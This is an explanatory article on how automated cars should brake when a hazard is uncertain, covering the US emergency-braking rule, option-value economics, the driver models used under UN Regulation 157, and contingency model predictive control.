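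The proposal would allow some extra time before braking. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 19.8 m to stop but only 16.4 m to slow to 25 km/h, so it can start braking about 0.2 seconds later if it only has to slow down. A system that looks ten times a second gets two more looks in that time, and in the base-rate example two more alarms raise the chance of a hazard from 1% to 99%. The extra time helps much less if the looks share a source of error.

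The regulator rejected the proposal, saying that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. It also denied that carmakers had to choose between early and accurate braking. At least one of the six 2023 models it tested met every pedestrian requirement. The insurers' institute gave the regulator broader figures, drawn from its own tests and from manufacturers' data. In those figures, 33 of 194 systems avoided the dummy in every daytime test condition, and 12 of 114 did so in every nighttime condition.

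The rule took effect in January 2025, and carmakers must comply by September 2029. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review it. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in April that litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers uncertain.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing compliance to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the delay by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the delay was still only a proposal in early December, and the legal deadline remained 2029. Perez quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. NHTSA has also asked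 for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. It now seems less sure than in 2024, when it said that well-designed systems should not brake falsely.

### Option value and irreversible choices

Economists have a more general argument for delay. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it is worth intact. A government can develop preserved land later, but it can't undo development. If better information is coming, preservation therefore has extra value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

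In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to firms. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year, which sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building now looks profitable.

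In the driving version of this argument, a full emergency stop corresponds to building the factory. By holding its speed for a few more sensor readings, the car keeps the choice open and avoids a stop that might prove to be a mistake. This supports waiting even when the car's current estimate slightly favors braking over continuing.

The main objection to waiting is that driving on may be the irreversible act, rather than braking. A car can release its brakes in a moment, but it can't get back the road it has used up. If the goal is to preserve the option to stop, the car should slow down.

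Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s gets its first alarm 40 m from a possible hazard. If the car holds its speed for a second, it has 25 m left and needs 23.6 m to stop, so it must decide within a tenth of a second. If it instead slows at 2 m/s² for that second, it has 26 m left and needs only 18.6 m. It can then hold 13 m/s for nearly 0.6 seconds before it must decide. If the alarm proves false at the end of the first second, regaining speed at the same rate leaves the car only about 0.13 seconds behind. Doing this for all the roughly 10,000 alarms in a million encounters would add about 22 minutes of delay in total.

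Easing off also shortens the gap behind only slightly. If the car slows by 2 m/s, a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time gets about 3 m closer before responding. The objection to waiting is weaker for more drastic actions. A full stop with another car close behind can cause a crash that releasing the brakes won't undo, and a swerve may put the car in the path of traffic it has not detected. While there is time to learn more, option value still favours waiting before taking those actions or, for a software agent, before permanently deleting a file.

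## The case for slowing early in proportion to risk

Supporters of graded caution think a car should routinely accept a small delay so that it can stop in a shorter distance, and should slow further as the risk rises. Their argument starts with how braking works.

### What a small reduction in speed buys

A car's energy grows with the square of its speed, and brakes working at a steady rate remove the same amount of energy in every metre. If a person appears at a distance x ahead, then

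(impact speed)² = v² − 2a(x − vt)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time.

In the earlier example, a person appears 20 m ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s hits the person at 7.1 m/s, while one travelling at 13.6 m/s stops just in time. Slowing by 1.4 m/s in advance therefore prevents a 7.1 m/s impact. To stop from 15 m/s in the same space, the car would have to brake at 9 m/s², about the Tempe car's maximum.

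The gain is so large because 3.6 m of braking slows a car from 15 to 13.2 m/s at the start of a stop, but from 7.1 m/s to zero at the end. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one starting at 13.2 m/s stops where one starting at 15 m/s is still moving at 7.1 m/s.

### How much to slow for one van

Suppose a car limited to 15 m/s covers 60 m in passing a van, and a person appears 20 m ahead of it with probability p. The best speed minimises

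60/v + p·h·(v² + 7v − 280)

The first term is the time spent passing the van. The second is the expected harm, where the bracket is the squared impact speed and h converts it into seconds of delay. Below 13.6 m/s the bracket is negative, which means the car can stop and the harm is zero.

At 15 m/s, each 1 m/s of slowing adds about 0.27 seconds and reduces the squared impact speed by about 37. Slowing is therefore worthwhile once p·h exceeds 0.27/37, or about 0.0072. As p·h rises further, the best speed falls, reaching 13.6 m/s when p·h is about 0.0095. It stays there at higher risks because driving more slowly would add time without further reducing harm.

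The result changes if all impacts are equally harmful, regardless of speed. Slowing from 15 to 14 m/s then achieves nothing, because the car still hits the person. The car has to slow to 13.6 m/s to avoid the impact, which adds a delay of 0.41 seconds. The best speed jumps from 15 to 13.6 m/s when p times the harm of an impact, measured in seconds, exceeds 0.41. When the distance is known, whether caution should be graded depends on how harm varies with impact speed. The American regulator took something close to the all-or-nothing view when it said that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. Carmakers who wanted to allow impacts at up to 25 km/h were assuming that harm rises with speed.

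Even if harm grows with the square of impact speed, the car should slow by degrees only over a narrow range of probabilities. Suppose an impact at 7.1 m/s is as bad as a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days. Then h is 20,000, and the car should start to slow when the chance of a person passes 1 in 2.8 million and be down to 13.6 m/s when it reaches about 1 in 2.1 million. On most streets with pedestrians the chance is probably higher than that, so in practice the car should drive at the speed from which it can stop.

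Slowing in proportion to risk matters much more when the distance to the person is uncertain. If the person is equally likely to appear anywhere from 0 to 40 m ahead, the expected squared impact speed is (v³/2 + v⁴/28)/40, so a car moving at any speed carries some risk.

| p·h | Best speed, person 20 m ahead | Best speed, person anywhere within 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 0.008 | 14.5 m/s | 15 m/s |
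| 0.01 | 13.6 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 0.02 | 13.6 m/s | 13.7 m/s |
| 0.1 | 13.6 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 1 | 13.6 m/s | 5.7 m/s |

In the right-hand column, the speed keeps falling as the risk rises. It would fall even if every impact counted the same, because each reduction in speed shortens the stretch of road in which the car would hit somebody. This is the better argument for proportional slowing, since it is rarely possible to predict where a hidden person will emerge.

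It also has the uncomfortable consequence of slowing the car to 5.7 m/s, or about 20 km/h, for a chance of only 1 in 20,000 when h is 20,000. Graubohm and colleagues had the same problem with their speed limits for passing parked vehicles.

### Four model drivers for a cut-in

Motorway cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, provide a more direct test. An automated system can see the slower vehicle but not its driver's intention. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, has applied since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The amended text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, allows these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h.

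No car can avoid a collision in every cut-in, so regulators must decide which collisions a system should have prevented. One method is to run the same cut-in with a simulated driver and see whether that driver would have crashed. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares four such driver models. These models set a minimum standard, and a manufacturer can use any controller that meets it.

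In the formulas below, v is the car's speed, w is the other vehicle's forward speed, and s is the gap between them along the road. All values are in metres and seconds. The *time to collision* (TTC), s/(v − w), is the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed.

The regulation's own rule uses a TTC threshold. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > (v − w)/(2 × 6) + 0.35

at the moment when the intruding vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The first term is the TTC needed to match speeds by braking at 6 m/s², and the second covers the delay. The other vehicle must hold its forward speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. To turn the rule into a driver, Mattas and colleagues simulated a car that does nothing until the intrusion. If the TTC is then below the threshold, or later falls below it, the car brakes at 6 m/s²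 after 0.35 seconds.

The regulation offers two driver models as guidance. The first, the *careful and competent driver*, allows for normal wandering by ignoring a vehicle's movement of up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Once a vehicle moves further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to react. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

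*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye developed, consists of rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. It defines a safe distance along the road:

vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

This assumes that the car accelerates at A for the whole reaction time ρ and then brakes at b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at B. Mattas and colleagues set ρ to 0.75 seconds, A to 3 m/s², and both b and B to 6 m/s².

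The safe sideways distance is 0.3 m plus D(u) for each vehicle, where u is its sideways speed towards the other and

D(u) = uρ + ½ρ² + (u + ρ)²/2

This formula uses sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s². The situation is dangerous only if both gaps are too small. In that case, the simulated driver brakes fully after the reaction time, with the same peak and build-up as the careful driver.

The *Fuzzy Safety Model* (FSM), which Mattas and colleagues proposed, became the regulation's second guidance model. "Fuzzy" means that it treats safety as a matter of degree. It first checks whether the other vehicle is ahead, moving towards the car's lane, and likely to arrive before the car has passed. For a slower vehicle with a side gap y and sideways speed u, the last condition is

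y/u < (s + the two vehicles' lengths)/(v − w) + 0.1

If all three conditions hold, the model calculates a proactive score from two distances:

S = 0.75v + v²/8 − w²/14 + 2

U = 0.75v + v²/12 − w²/14

S is the gap the car would need to stop comfortably, at 4 m/s², if the other vehicle braked at 7 m/s². U is the gap the car would need if it instead braked at its maximum of 6 m/s². The proactive score is 0 if s − 2 is at least S and 1 if s − 2 is at most U. In between, the score is (S + 2 − s)/(S − U).

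A second, critical score assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed. If c is the car's current braking, capped at 4 m/s², its speed after the reaction time will be v′ = v − 0.75c. The gap will have shrunk by

d = 0.75 × ((v + v′)/2 − w)

The critical score rises from 0 to 1 as s falls from d + (v′ − w)²/8 to d + (v′ − w)²/12. If v′ is already no higher than w, both limits become (v − w)²/(2c). The braking rate is then

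- 4 × the proactive score, if the critical score is 0
- 4 + 2 × the critical score, otherwise

Braking starts after 0.75 seconds, and deceleration then increases at 12.65 m/s³. Mattas and colleagues used 3 m/s² for comfortable braking in their tests instead of the regulation's 4 m/s².

The TTC rule and the careful driver respond late and at full strength. RSS and FSM both respond early, but FSM adjusts the strength of its response by degrees while RSS responds at full strength. Comparing the two therefore helps to separate the benefit of acting early from the benefit of grading the response.

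### One cut-in through the models

A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A vehicle 25 m ahead in the next lane is doing 15 m/s and starts to drift across at 0.75 m/s. The side gap between them is 1.6 m, with the lane marking halfway across it, so the vehicle will be in front of the car after 2.1 seconds.

The careful driver ignores the first half-second of drift. Perception and reaction take another 1.15 seconds, and by then only 8.5 m remain. The car needs 9.5 m to match the other vehicle's speed, so it runs into that vehicle.

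FSM detects a risk immediately. At these speeds U is about 55 m, so the proactive score is 1 and the model commands at least comfortable braking. The brakes come on at 0.75 seconds, when the gap is 17.5 m. The critical score is briefly above 0 but returns to 0 before braking reaches 4 m/s², so the car never brakes harder than that.

| Model | Braking starts | Hardest braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
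| TTC rule | 1.8 s | 6 m/s² | Hits the vehicle, closing at 4.2 m/s |
| Careful driver | 1.65 s | 7.6 m/s² | Hits the vehicle, closing at 3.8 m/s |
| RSS | 0.75 s | 7.6 m/s² | Avoids it by 8.0 m |
| FSM | 0.75 s | 4 m/s² | Avoids it by 3.4 m |

Braking 0.9 seconds earlier prevents the crash, whether the braking is full or moderate. Moderate braking is gentler but leaves less than half the margin that full braking does.

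The benefit of grading is clearer when the gap starts at 70 m. FSM first brakes at about 2 m/s² and never exceeds 4 m/s². RSS starts braking fully when the vehicles are still 55 m apart. The careful driver waits five seconds, until the TTC falls to 2 seconds, and then brakes at 7.6 m/s². All three avoid the collision, but only FSM does so without braking hard.

### The models on recorded traffic

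Mattas and colleagues ran all four models on drone recordings of German motorways. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins. The human drivers avoided a crash in every one, so a model that crashes in any of these cases wrongly classes it as unavoidable. The researchers also collected 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes throughout, so any braking by a model in these cases was unnecessary.

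| Model | Real cut-ins wrongly classed as unavoidable | Pairs with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | 14 of 99 | 0 |
| Careful driver | 9 of 99 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 of 99 | 786 (0.3%) |
| FSM | 0 of 99 | 15,782 (6.5%) |

In the cut-ins that the two late models failed, the human drivers had seen the manoeuvre coming and eased off, and they never braked harder than 3 m/s². FSM avoided the same collisions at no more than 4 m/s². This is good evidence that early, mild braking can replace later emergency braking, although some of the careful driver model's nine failures may come from how the team implemented it. Their version waits for a fixed 0.72 m of extra sideways movement, which takes longer than the regulation's 0.4 seconds in a slow cut-in.

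FSM braked needlessly 20 times as often as RSS, but mostly gently. RSS braked hard whenever it braked, in one case slowing the car by 25 m/s. In some of the team's artificial cut-ins, RSS caused the collision by braking hard and early. The car would have passed before the other vehicle reached its lane, but the braking put it in that vehicle's path. FSM avoids these collisions because it checks which vehicle will be first to reach the point where their paths cross.

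Gentle braking looks less effective in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, where De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) replayed 362 real cut-ins at ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds of travel down to 0.2 seconds. In the 3,620 runs, FSM collided 387 times, compared with 266 for RSS, 349 for the TTC rule and 538 for the careful driver. Some of these collisions were side impacts that braking may not be able to prevent. Still, mild or moderate braking is not enough when a vehicle cuts in very close, and FSM's maximum braking of 6 m/s² is weaker than that of RSS. A graded system does not need that limit and can keep full braking at the top of its range.

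The models that slow early, RSS and FSM, collided far less often when a vehicle ahead braked. In 4,820 runs, RSS collided 6 times and FSM 15 times, compared with 1,303 times for the careful driver model and 2,202 for the TTC rule. The comparison puts the TTC rule at a disadvantage because regulators wrote it only for cut-ins.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, found a similar order in simulated urban crashes generated to expose faults in a driving system. RSS would have avoided 97.1% of them, FSM 88.7% and a version of the careful driver 79.7%. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the team had trained its generator to produce avoidable crashes. But they fit the other results, in which acting early prevents more collisions and braking fully prevents a few more.

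Early action also needs an early sign of danger. Mattas and colleagues simulated a vehicle ahead that changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. At 60 km/h, RSS, FSM and the careful driver always stopped in time. At 110 km/h, each hit the obstacle in a few cases, and the ability to anticipate made no difference because there was no earlier sign of the obstacle. Only keeping a longer following distance or a lower speed at all times would have helped.

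### Time, comfort and predictability

An obvious objection to graded caution is that a car that keeps braking slightly will be slow, uncomfortable and hard for others to predict. The lost time is the least serious of these problems. A car that slows from 30 to 28 m/s at 2 m/s² and regains its speed at 1 m/s² loses 3 m, or a tenth of a second. If that happened in 6.5% of encounters, it would add about 0.65 seconds over 100 encounters. Slowing for hidden pedestrians in a street of parked vehicles adds far more time, as the low speeds in the van example suggest.

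On comfort, Mattas and colleagues report that FSM braked hard less often and lost less speed than the human drivers in the same recordings. The comparison favors FSM because the human drivers, who slowed at some point in 190,063 of the 243,897 pairs, were responding to all the traffic around them, while the simulated car was responding only to one vehicle that never entered its lane. In real traffic, the car would brake needlessly for such vehicles in addition to its ordinary braking.

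Predictability is the most serious concern. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the regulation's two guidance models on 38 near-crashes recorded in an American study of volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each driver's evasive braking and let a model take over. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a collision.

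The careful driver model typically braked half a second later than the human and crashed three times. All three crashes involved fast sideways movement, which the model's fixed delays do not account for. FSM never crashed and typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver would not brake at every small sideways movement in the next lane.

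Olleja and colleagues' sample probably exaggerates how early FSM brakes. The original study mostly selected events because the driver had braked hard or swerved, so it would usually miss drivers who noticed the danger and eased off. Olleja and colleagues think the drivers in their sample were more likely to be average or below average than careful. A model of a careful driver should therefore brake earlier than these drivers did, though perhaps not 2 seconds earlier.

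The formulas show where the oversensitivity comes from. Suppose the car is doing 25 m/s, and a vehicle 40 m ahead in the next lane is doing 23 m/s and drifting towards the car's lane at 0.1 m/s, as any vehicle might. The vehicle would take 16 seconds to cross the side gap of 1.6 m, and the car would take 20 seconds to catch up with it. FSM still counts the vehicle as a risk and requests braking at 3.3 m/s², which is more than the 2.5 m/s² at which a car fails the American tests for false braking.

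This happens because FSM does not adjust its braking to the probability that the vehicle will cut in. Its check on sideways movement gives a yes or no, and after a yes, the braking depends only on speeds and distances. In the van example, by contrast, a lower probability meant a higher speed. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other vehicle would enter the lane. Scaling the braking by the probability of a cut-in would have a similar effect and should produce fewer and weaker false alarms, without waiting for the vehicle to cross the line.

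Early braking can also be easier for following drivers to handle than late, hard braking. If each driver in a line brakes a little harder than the one in front, a small slowdown grows as it travels back, which engineers call *string instability*. The UNECE text requires systems to restore their following distance after a cut-in without harsh braking, using strategies that counter this effect. It also classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. FSM's comfortable range stays below that threshold, while the careful driver and RSS exceed it whenever they brake fully. But frequent mild braking could also start slowdowns that grow this way, and tests of one car at a time can't show how often it would.

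Designers also have to choose how to measure risk. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 measures of driving safety, including RSS, FSM and the TTC rule, on car-following data. Average agreement between pairs of measures was 0.65, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Two cars could therefore both slow in proportion to risk and still respond quite differently to the same vehicle ahead. That makes graded caution harder for other drivers to learn to predict, unless manufacturers settle on similar measures.

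## The case for a shared first move and a later commitment

On the third view, a car facing a possible cut-in should choose a first move that leaves it able to handle the cut-in but has little downside if the other vehicle stays in its lane. It should do this rather than brake as if the cut-in were certain, as the Fuzzy Safety Model tends to, or wait until the other vehicle crosses the line.

A *contingency plan* has one shared opening and a separate continuation for each possible outcome. Its *branching time* is the moment when the planner assumes it will learn the outcome, so the continuations can differ from then on. For the software agent clearing a shared drive, archiving the doubtful folder is a good opening because the agent can still delete or restore it later.

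*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, divides methods by whether the system already knows which case it faces. A *reactive* method, such as automatic emergency braking, responds once it has observed a hazard or reliably inferred one. A *proactive* method plans while several cases are still possible. A cut-in is unresolved whether its probability is 10% or 60%, so the system needs a proactive method in either case. The review suggests 95% as an example of the confidence at which a planner might treat the case as known.

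Reactive methods fail when a hazard appears too close for the car to stop. A proactive planner tries to keep the car out of such positions before it can detect whether anyone is there. But it plans only a few seconds ahead, so Zheng and colleagues recommend that every continuation end in a state from which a safety filter could keep the car safe indefinitely. They find that engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly use proactive methods for the intentions of other road users.

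### Two plans, one first command

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a standard way to drive an automated car. Many times a second, the controller computes the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first command, and starts again from the car's new position. Ordinary MPC plans for one forecast, as if the best current estimate were known to be true. This is called *certainty equivalence*.

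Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, added a second plan. Their controller repeats four steps:

1. It measures the car's state and starts both plans from there.
2. It gives the normal plan the usual goals, such as following the lane smoothly, and no information about the hazard. The emergency plan has to keep the car safe if the hazard is real, but comfort doesn't count.
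3. It computes both plans together and requires their first commands to be identical.
4. It carries out that command and begins again.

The command the controller carries out is the start of both plans, so the controller never has to choose between them. If the hazard turns out not to exist, the engineer's constraint disappears and the car returns to its normal path. The shared command lasts only 20 milliseconds, but the same requirement applies in every cycle, so the car can't get into a position it can't safely escape as long as the model is accurate.

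### A corner that might be icy

Alsterda and colleagues tested the controller on an automated Volkswagen GTI making a left turn on snow, with possible ice ahead. They set the coefficient of friction, which limits the tyres' grip, to 0.25 for snow in the normal plan and 0.10 for ice in the emergency plan. The emergency plan therefore modelled the hazard as lower friction rather than as an obstacle.

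At 5 m/s, the speed of the snow test, the tightest curve a car can hold has a radius of about 10 m on snow and 25 m on ice.

On snow, the ordinary controller followed the centre of the lane. The contingency controller moved wide before the corner and turned in early, which made the curve gentler. There was no ice, so this was a false alarm, and its effect was a slightly different path through the bend.

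On polished ice, the car with the ordinary controller again followed the centre of the lane, lost control, and slid off the road until it reached snow on the far side. The car with the contingency controller took the wider line and left the road by only 20 cm. No manoeuvre could have saved the first car once it was on the ice, so the benefit here came entirely from what the second car did before reaching it.

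The 20 cm also shows the limits of the guarantee. The controller used a simplified tyre model that sometimes predicted more grip than the ice provided, so the car could not always follow the emergency plan. The controller could only steer, and a separate program had fixed the speed in advance. A car that can barely hold a curve at 5 m/s on snow could hold the same curve on ice at about 3.2 m/s. Alsterda and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest solution.

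### How large the first move should be

In a later version of the controller, an engineer sets a weight P between 0 and 1 for the emergency plan. The controller then minimises

(1 − P) × cost of the normal plan + P × cost of the emergency plan

with the first command still shared. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, illustrate the effect with a point that moves one unit forward per step towards a hurdle N steps away. The hurdle may rise to a height h, and each upward move u costs u².

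Without the hurdle, the point would never move up, so the shared first move adds u² to the total cost. The emergency plan spreads the remaining climb evenly over the other N − 1 steps, which adds P(h − u)²/(N − 1). The sum is smallest when

u = hP/(P + N − 1)

With ten steps and a height of 1, the first move is 0 when P is 0, 0.027 when P is 0.25, and 0.1 when P is 1. The last value is the first move of the worst-case plan, which climbs as if the hurdle were certain to rise. A contingency planner can therefore behave as either of the other two views describes. When P is 0, it waits and then acts sharply, and its early response grows almost in proportion to P.

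The best value of P can be quite different from the probability of the hazard. When the simulated hurdle had a 10% chance of starting to rise at each step, and so about a 65% chance of starting within ten steps, a P of about 0.25 performed best on average. Part of the gap arises because a hurdle that starts rising late doesn't get high enough to matter.

Alsterda and Gerdes then drove a two-tonne research car at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door might open. With P at 0.25, the car moved about 11 cm away from the centre of its lane before the door opened, and then steered around it. With P at 0, it stayed in the centre until the door began to open. It then had to steer harder than at any other setting, and reached the limit on how fast it could turn its wheels.

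If the door had stayed shut, the false alarm would have shifted the car 11 cm in its lane. That is a strong answer to the worry that early caution produces disruptive false alarms, at least where a small change of position is enough. However, the test didn't include detection, since the researchers gave the car the door's location, maximum width and opening speed in advance.

### A pedestrian who might turn back

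Other road users also respond to the car, which a fixed hazard constraint leaves out. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, consider a car approaching a jaywalking pedestrian in the middle of the road. The pedestrian may be heading for the left or the right side, and the car has to pass behind them. It makes one plan for each case and minimises

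b(left) × J(left) + b(right) × J(right)

where b is the car's belief in a case and J is the cost of its plan for that case. Each plan must avoid a collision in its own case. The two plans must also use the same commands at every step before the branching time.

The model includes two versions of the pedestrian, one for each destination, and each has its own costs and reacts to the car's plan for that case. The solution is an *equilibrium*, in which neither the car nor either version of the pedestrian could do better by changing plan alone. (In practice, the software looks only for plans that no small change would improve.)

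If the car estimates that the pedestrian will probably go left, it edges forward on a path that suits that case but keeps a workable plan for the other. When the estimate changes, the car's first move shifts towards the more likely case. The plan for the less likely case must still meet its safety constraint unless the estimated probability of that case falls to zero.

### What the car expects to learn

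The branching time affects the plan at least as much as the belief does. If the plans branch at the first step, they need not share any commands, and each is the plan that would be ideal if its case were known to be true. A real car can follow only one of them, so it has to pick the plan for the likelier case, which is certainty equivalence. When the two cases are equally likely, the car has a 50% chance of being on a collision course.

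If the branching time is set to the end of the plan, the car needs one sequence of commands that works in both cases. Peters and colleagues call this *fixed uncertainty*. The car will learn more and replan, but its current plan doesn't account for this. Because either side of the road could be blocked, the car slows sharply.

In the parked van example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a person may be standing out of sight 40 m ahead. The car brakes at a steady rate until the branching time, when it detects whether anyone is there. If someone is, it must be able to stop in time by braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. If nobody is, it accelerates back to 15 m/s at 2 m/s².

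| When the car expects to know | Braking until then | Speed by then | Time lost if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 s | None | 15 m/s | None |
| After 1.5 s | 1.2 m/s² | 13.1 m/s | 0.15 s |
| After 2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 11.0 m/s | 0.5 s |
| After 3 s | 2.7 m/s² | 7.0 m/s | 1.9 s |
| Never within the plan | 2.8 m/s² | Plans to stop | Plans to stop regardless |

The table does not include the probability that a person is present. In this case, the right amount of early braking depends on how soon the car will be able to determine whether one is, which neither a confidence threshold nor a rule based on risk alone accounts for.

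Peters and colleagues computed the cost of the car's plans for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian. The average cost was lower when the plans branched at step 5, about a second ahead, than when they branched at step 25, the end of the five-second plan. The difference was especially large when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because they would have left the road by the time the car arrived, whichever way they went.

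That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because requiring the plans to agree for longer gives the car fewer options and so usually raises the planned cost. An earlier branching time will usually have a lower planned cost even if the car is wrong about when it will learn which plan to follow.

A fairer test is to let the car drive and replan as it learns. Peters and colleagues did this in six-second simulations of the jaywalker and of motorway overtaking, with five levels of noise in the other road users' behaviour. The certainty-equivalent planner failed significantly more often than the planners that allowed for both cases, all of which failed in under 1% of runs. A contingency planner that estimated its branching time as it drove also did better on the objective function than the fixed-uncertainty planner. In one example, the first observations pointed to the wrong case. The certainty-equivalent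 car committed to that case and hit the pedestrian, the fixed-uncertainty car braked until it was clear which case was true, and the contingency car got past without heavy braking.

Much of the saving depended on the estimate of the branching time. When the planner always assumed it would know the answer one step later, it was still safe but lost its cost advantage. The controller in the ice test makes the same assumption by sharing only one command, as does the QMDP approximation, a common shortcut in planning under uncertainty. A planner with perfect knowledge of the branching time did better than all the others, so the estimate could still be improved.

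### Choosing the branching time

Most planners use a rule of thumb to predict when the evidence will arrive. Peters and colleagues' planner assumes that the pedestrian follows the path predicted for one case, and calculates how its belief would change with new observations. It repeats this for the other case and takes the later of the two times at which the belief would be nearly settled, which means about 96% certainty when there are two cases. Unlike an emergency-braking threshold, this one does not delay the car's response, because the car is already driving in a way that suits both cases.

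Other rules are based on how far the predicted futures have separated. Zheng and colleagues describe one that picks the latest time at which the car's own plans for the different cases are still within a set distance of each other. Such rules are quick and easy to understand, but engineers have to tune their thresholds.

A stricter method ignores when the evidence will arrive and calculates the last moment at which the car can still respond safely to every outcome. If the car in the example holds its speed, that moment comes after 1.1 seconds. The method gives a strong guarantee if the model is right, but it can be overcautious because it allows for the worst behaviour of everyone involved.

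The car needs to compare when it will know the answer with the last moment it can safely respond. If it will know after 1 second and has until 1.1 seconds to respond, it can hold its speed. If it will not know until 2 seconds, it has to slow down now to delay the last safe moment. Braking at the rates in the table provides this delay.

*Deferred-decision trajectory optimisation*, which Zheng and colleagues credit to Elango and colleagues, optimises the path and the time of commitment (the branching time) together. Its cost function includes an allowance for the value of information, so the planner can accept a slightly worse path to keep its options open for longer. (Noise can also favour a delayed choice in optimal control.) Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using a safety calculation to set the latest permissible branching time and an optimiser to choose the best time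 before it. They warn that optimising the branching time fast enough is hard in dense traffic.

Underestimating how long the evidence will take can be dangerous. Suppose the car in the example expects the evidence after 1 second, but it takes 1.5 seconds. If the car has held its speed, it detects the person from 17.5 m away and hits them at 9.2 m/s. A planner that keeps an emergency stop available in every cycle would avoid this by braking hard at 1.1 seconds, but that would make it a late, all-or-nothing system. In *RACP*, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) describe a worse possibility, in which the car reaches its branching time, wrongly assumes the uncertainty is resolved, and follows the wrong branch into a collision. They add that the probabilities from prediction software are often poor, and their own planner updates its beliefs from observations.

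### When answers arrive at different times

A single branching time assumes that all the uncertainty disappears at once. With two pedestrians, it may become clear what the first will do well before the second has moved. If the car branches then, it commits too soon with respect to the second pedestrian, but if it waits for both, it can't use the information it already has about the first.

Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, give each uncertainty its own branching time. If two pedestrians may each go left or right, there are four cases, each with its own plan. All four plans begin the same way. They split into two pairs once the first pedestrian's direction is clear, and each pair splits once the second's is clear.

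In 100 simulated crossings, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. Success meant getting past both pedestrians in time without breaking a safety limit, so a car that stopped and never got through counted as a failure. Both planners succeeded in 62 runs. The new one also completed 32 runs that the old one had failed, but failed 4 that the old one had completed. In the 62 runs where both succeeded, the new planner's costs were 15% lower and its commands varied 26% less.

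Its remaining failures tended to occur when the pedestrians were close together or the second one moved late. In some, the car had not prepared enough for the second pedestrian and had to stop. In others, the software failed to find plans that agreed properly, and the car broke a safety limit.

### Postponing the decision

Another planner, described in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026), lets the car put off the full decision if a quick check shows that this is safe. It allows this when, for example, another vehicle is within 9 m and the probabilities of its two likeliest actions differ by less than 25 percentage points. The software tests a small set of simple steering and speed commands against every predicted behaviour for up to 1.5 seconds. If the best command keeps a minimum distance from everything,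 the car follows it for a tenth of a second, and then the software decides again. Otherwise, the software computes a full plan.

The car postponed its decision in 10.5% of all steps, and in 16.5% to 22% of steps at intersections. Manas and Paschke recorded no failures to give way in the 1,031 postponed steps at intersections. But they offer no formal guarantee for these steps, and the check covers only 1.5 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² for that long slows a car by 10.5 m/s, so a car travelling at 15 m/s would still be moving when the check ends.

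Their full planner has no branches, and its results also challenge contingency planning. Like a fixed-uncertainty planner, it looks for one path that is safe under every predicted behaviour. It succeeded in 99.3% of 300 simulated runs with no collisions, while two branching planners succeeded in 45% and 49%.

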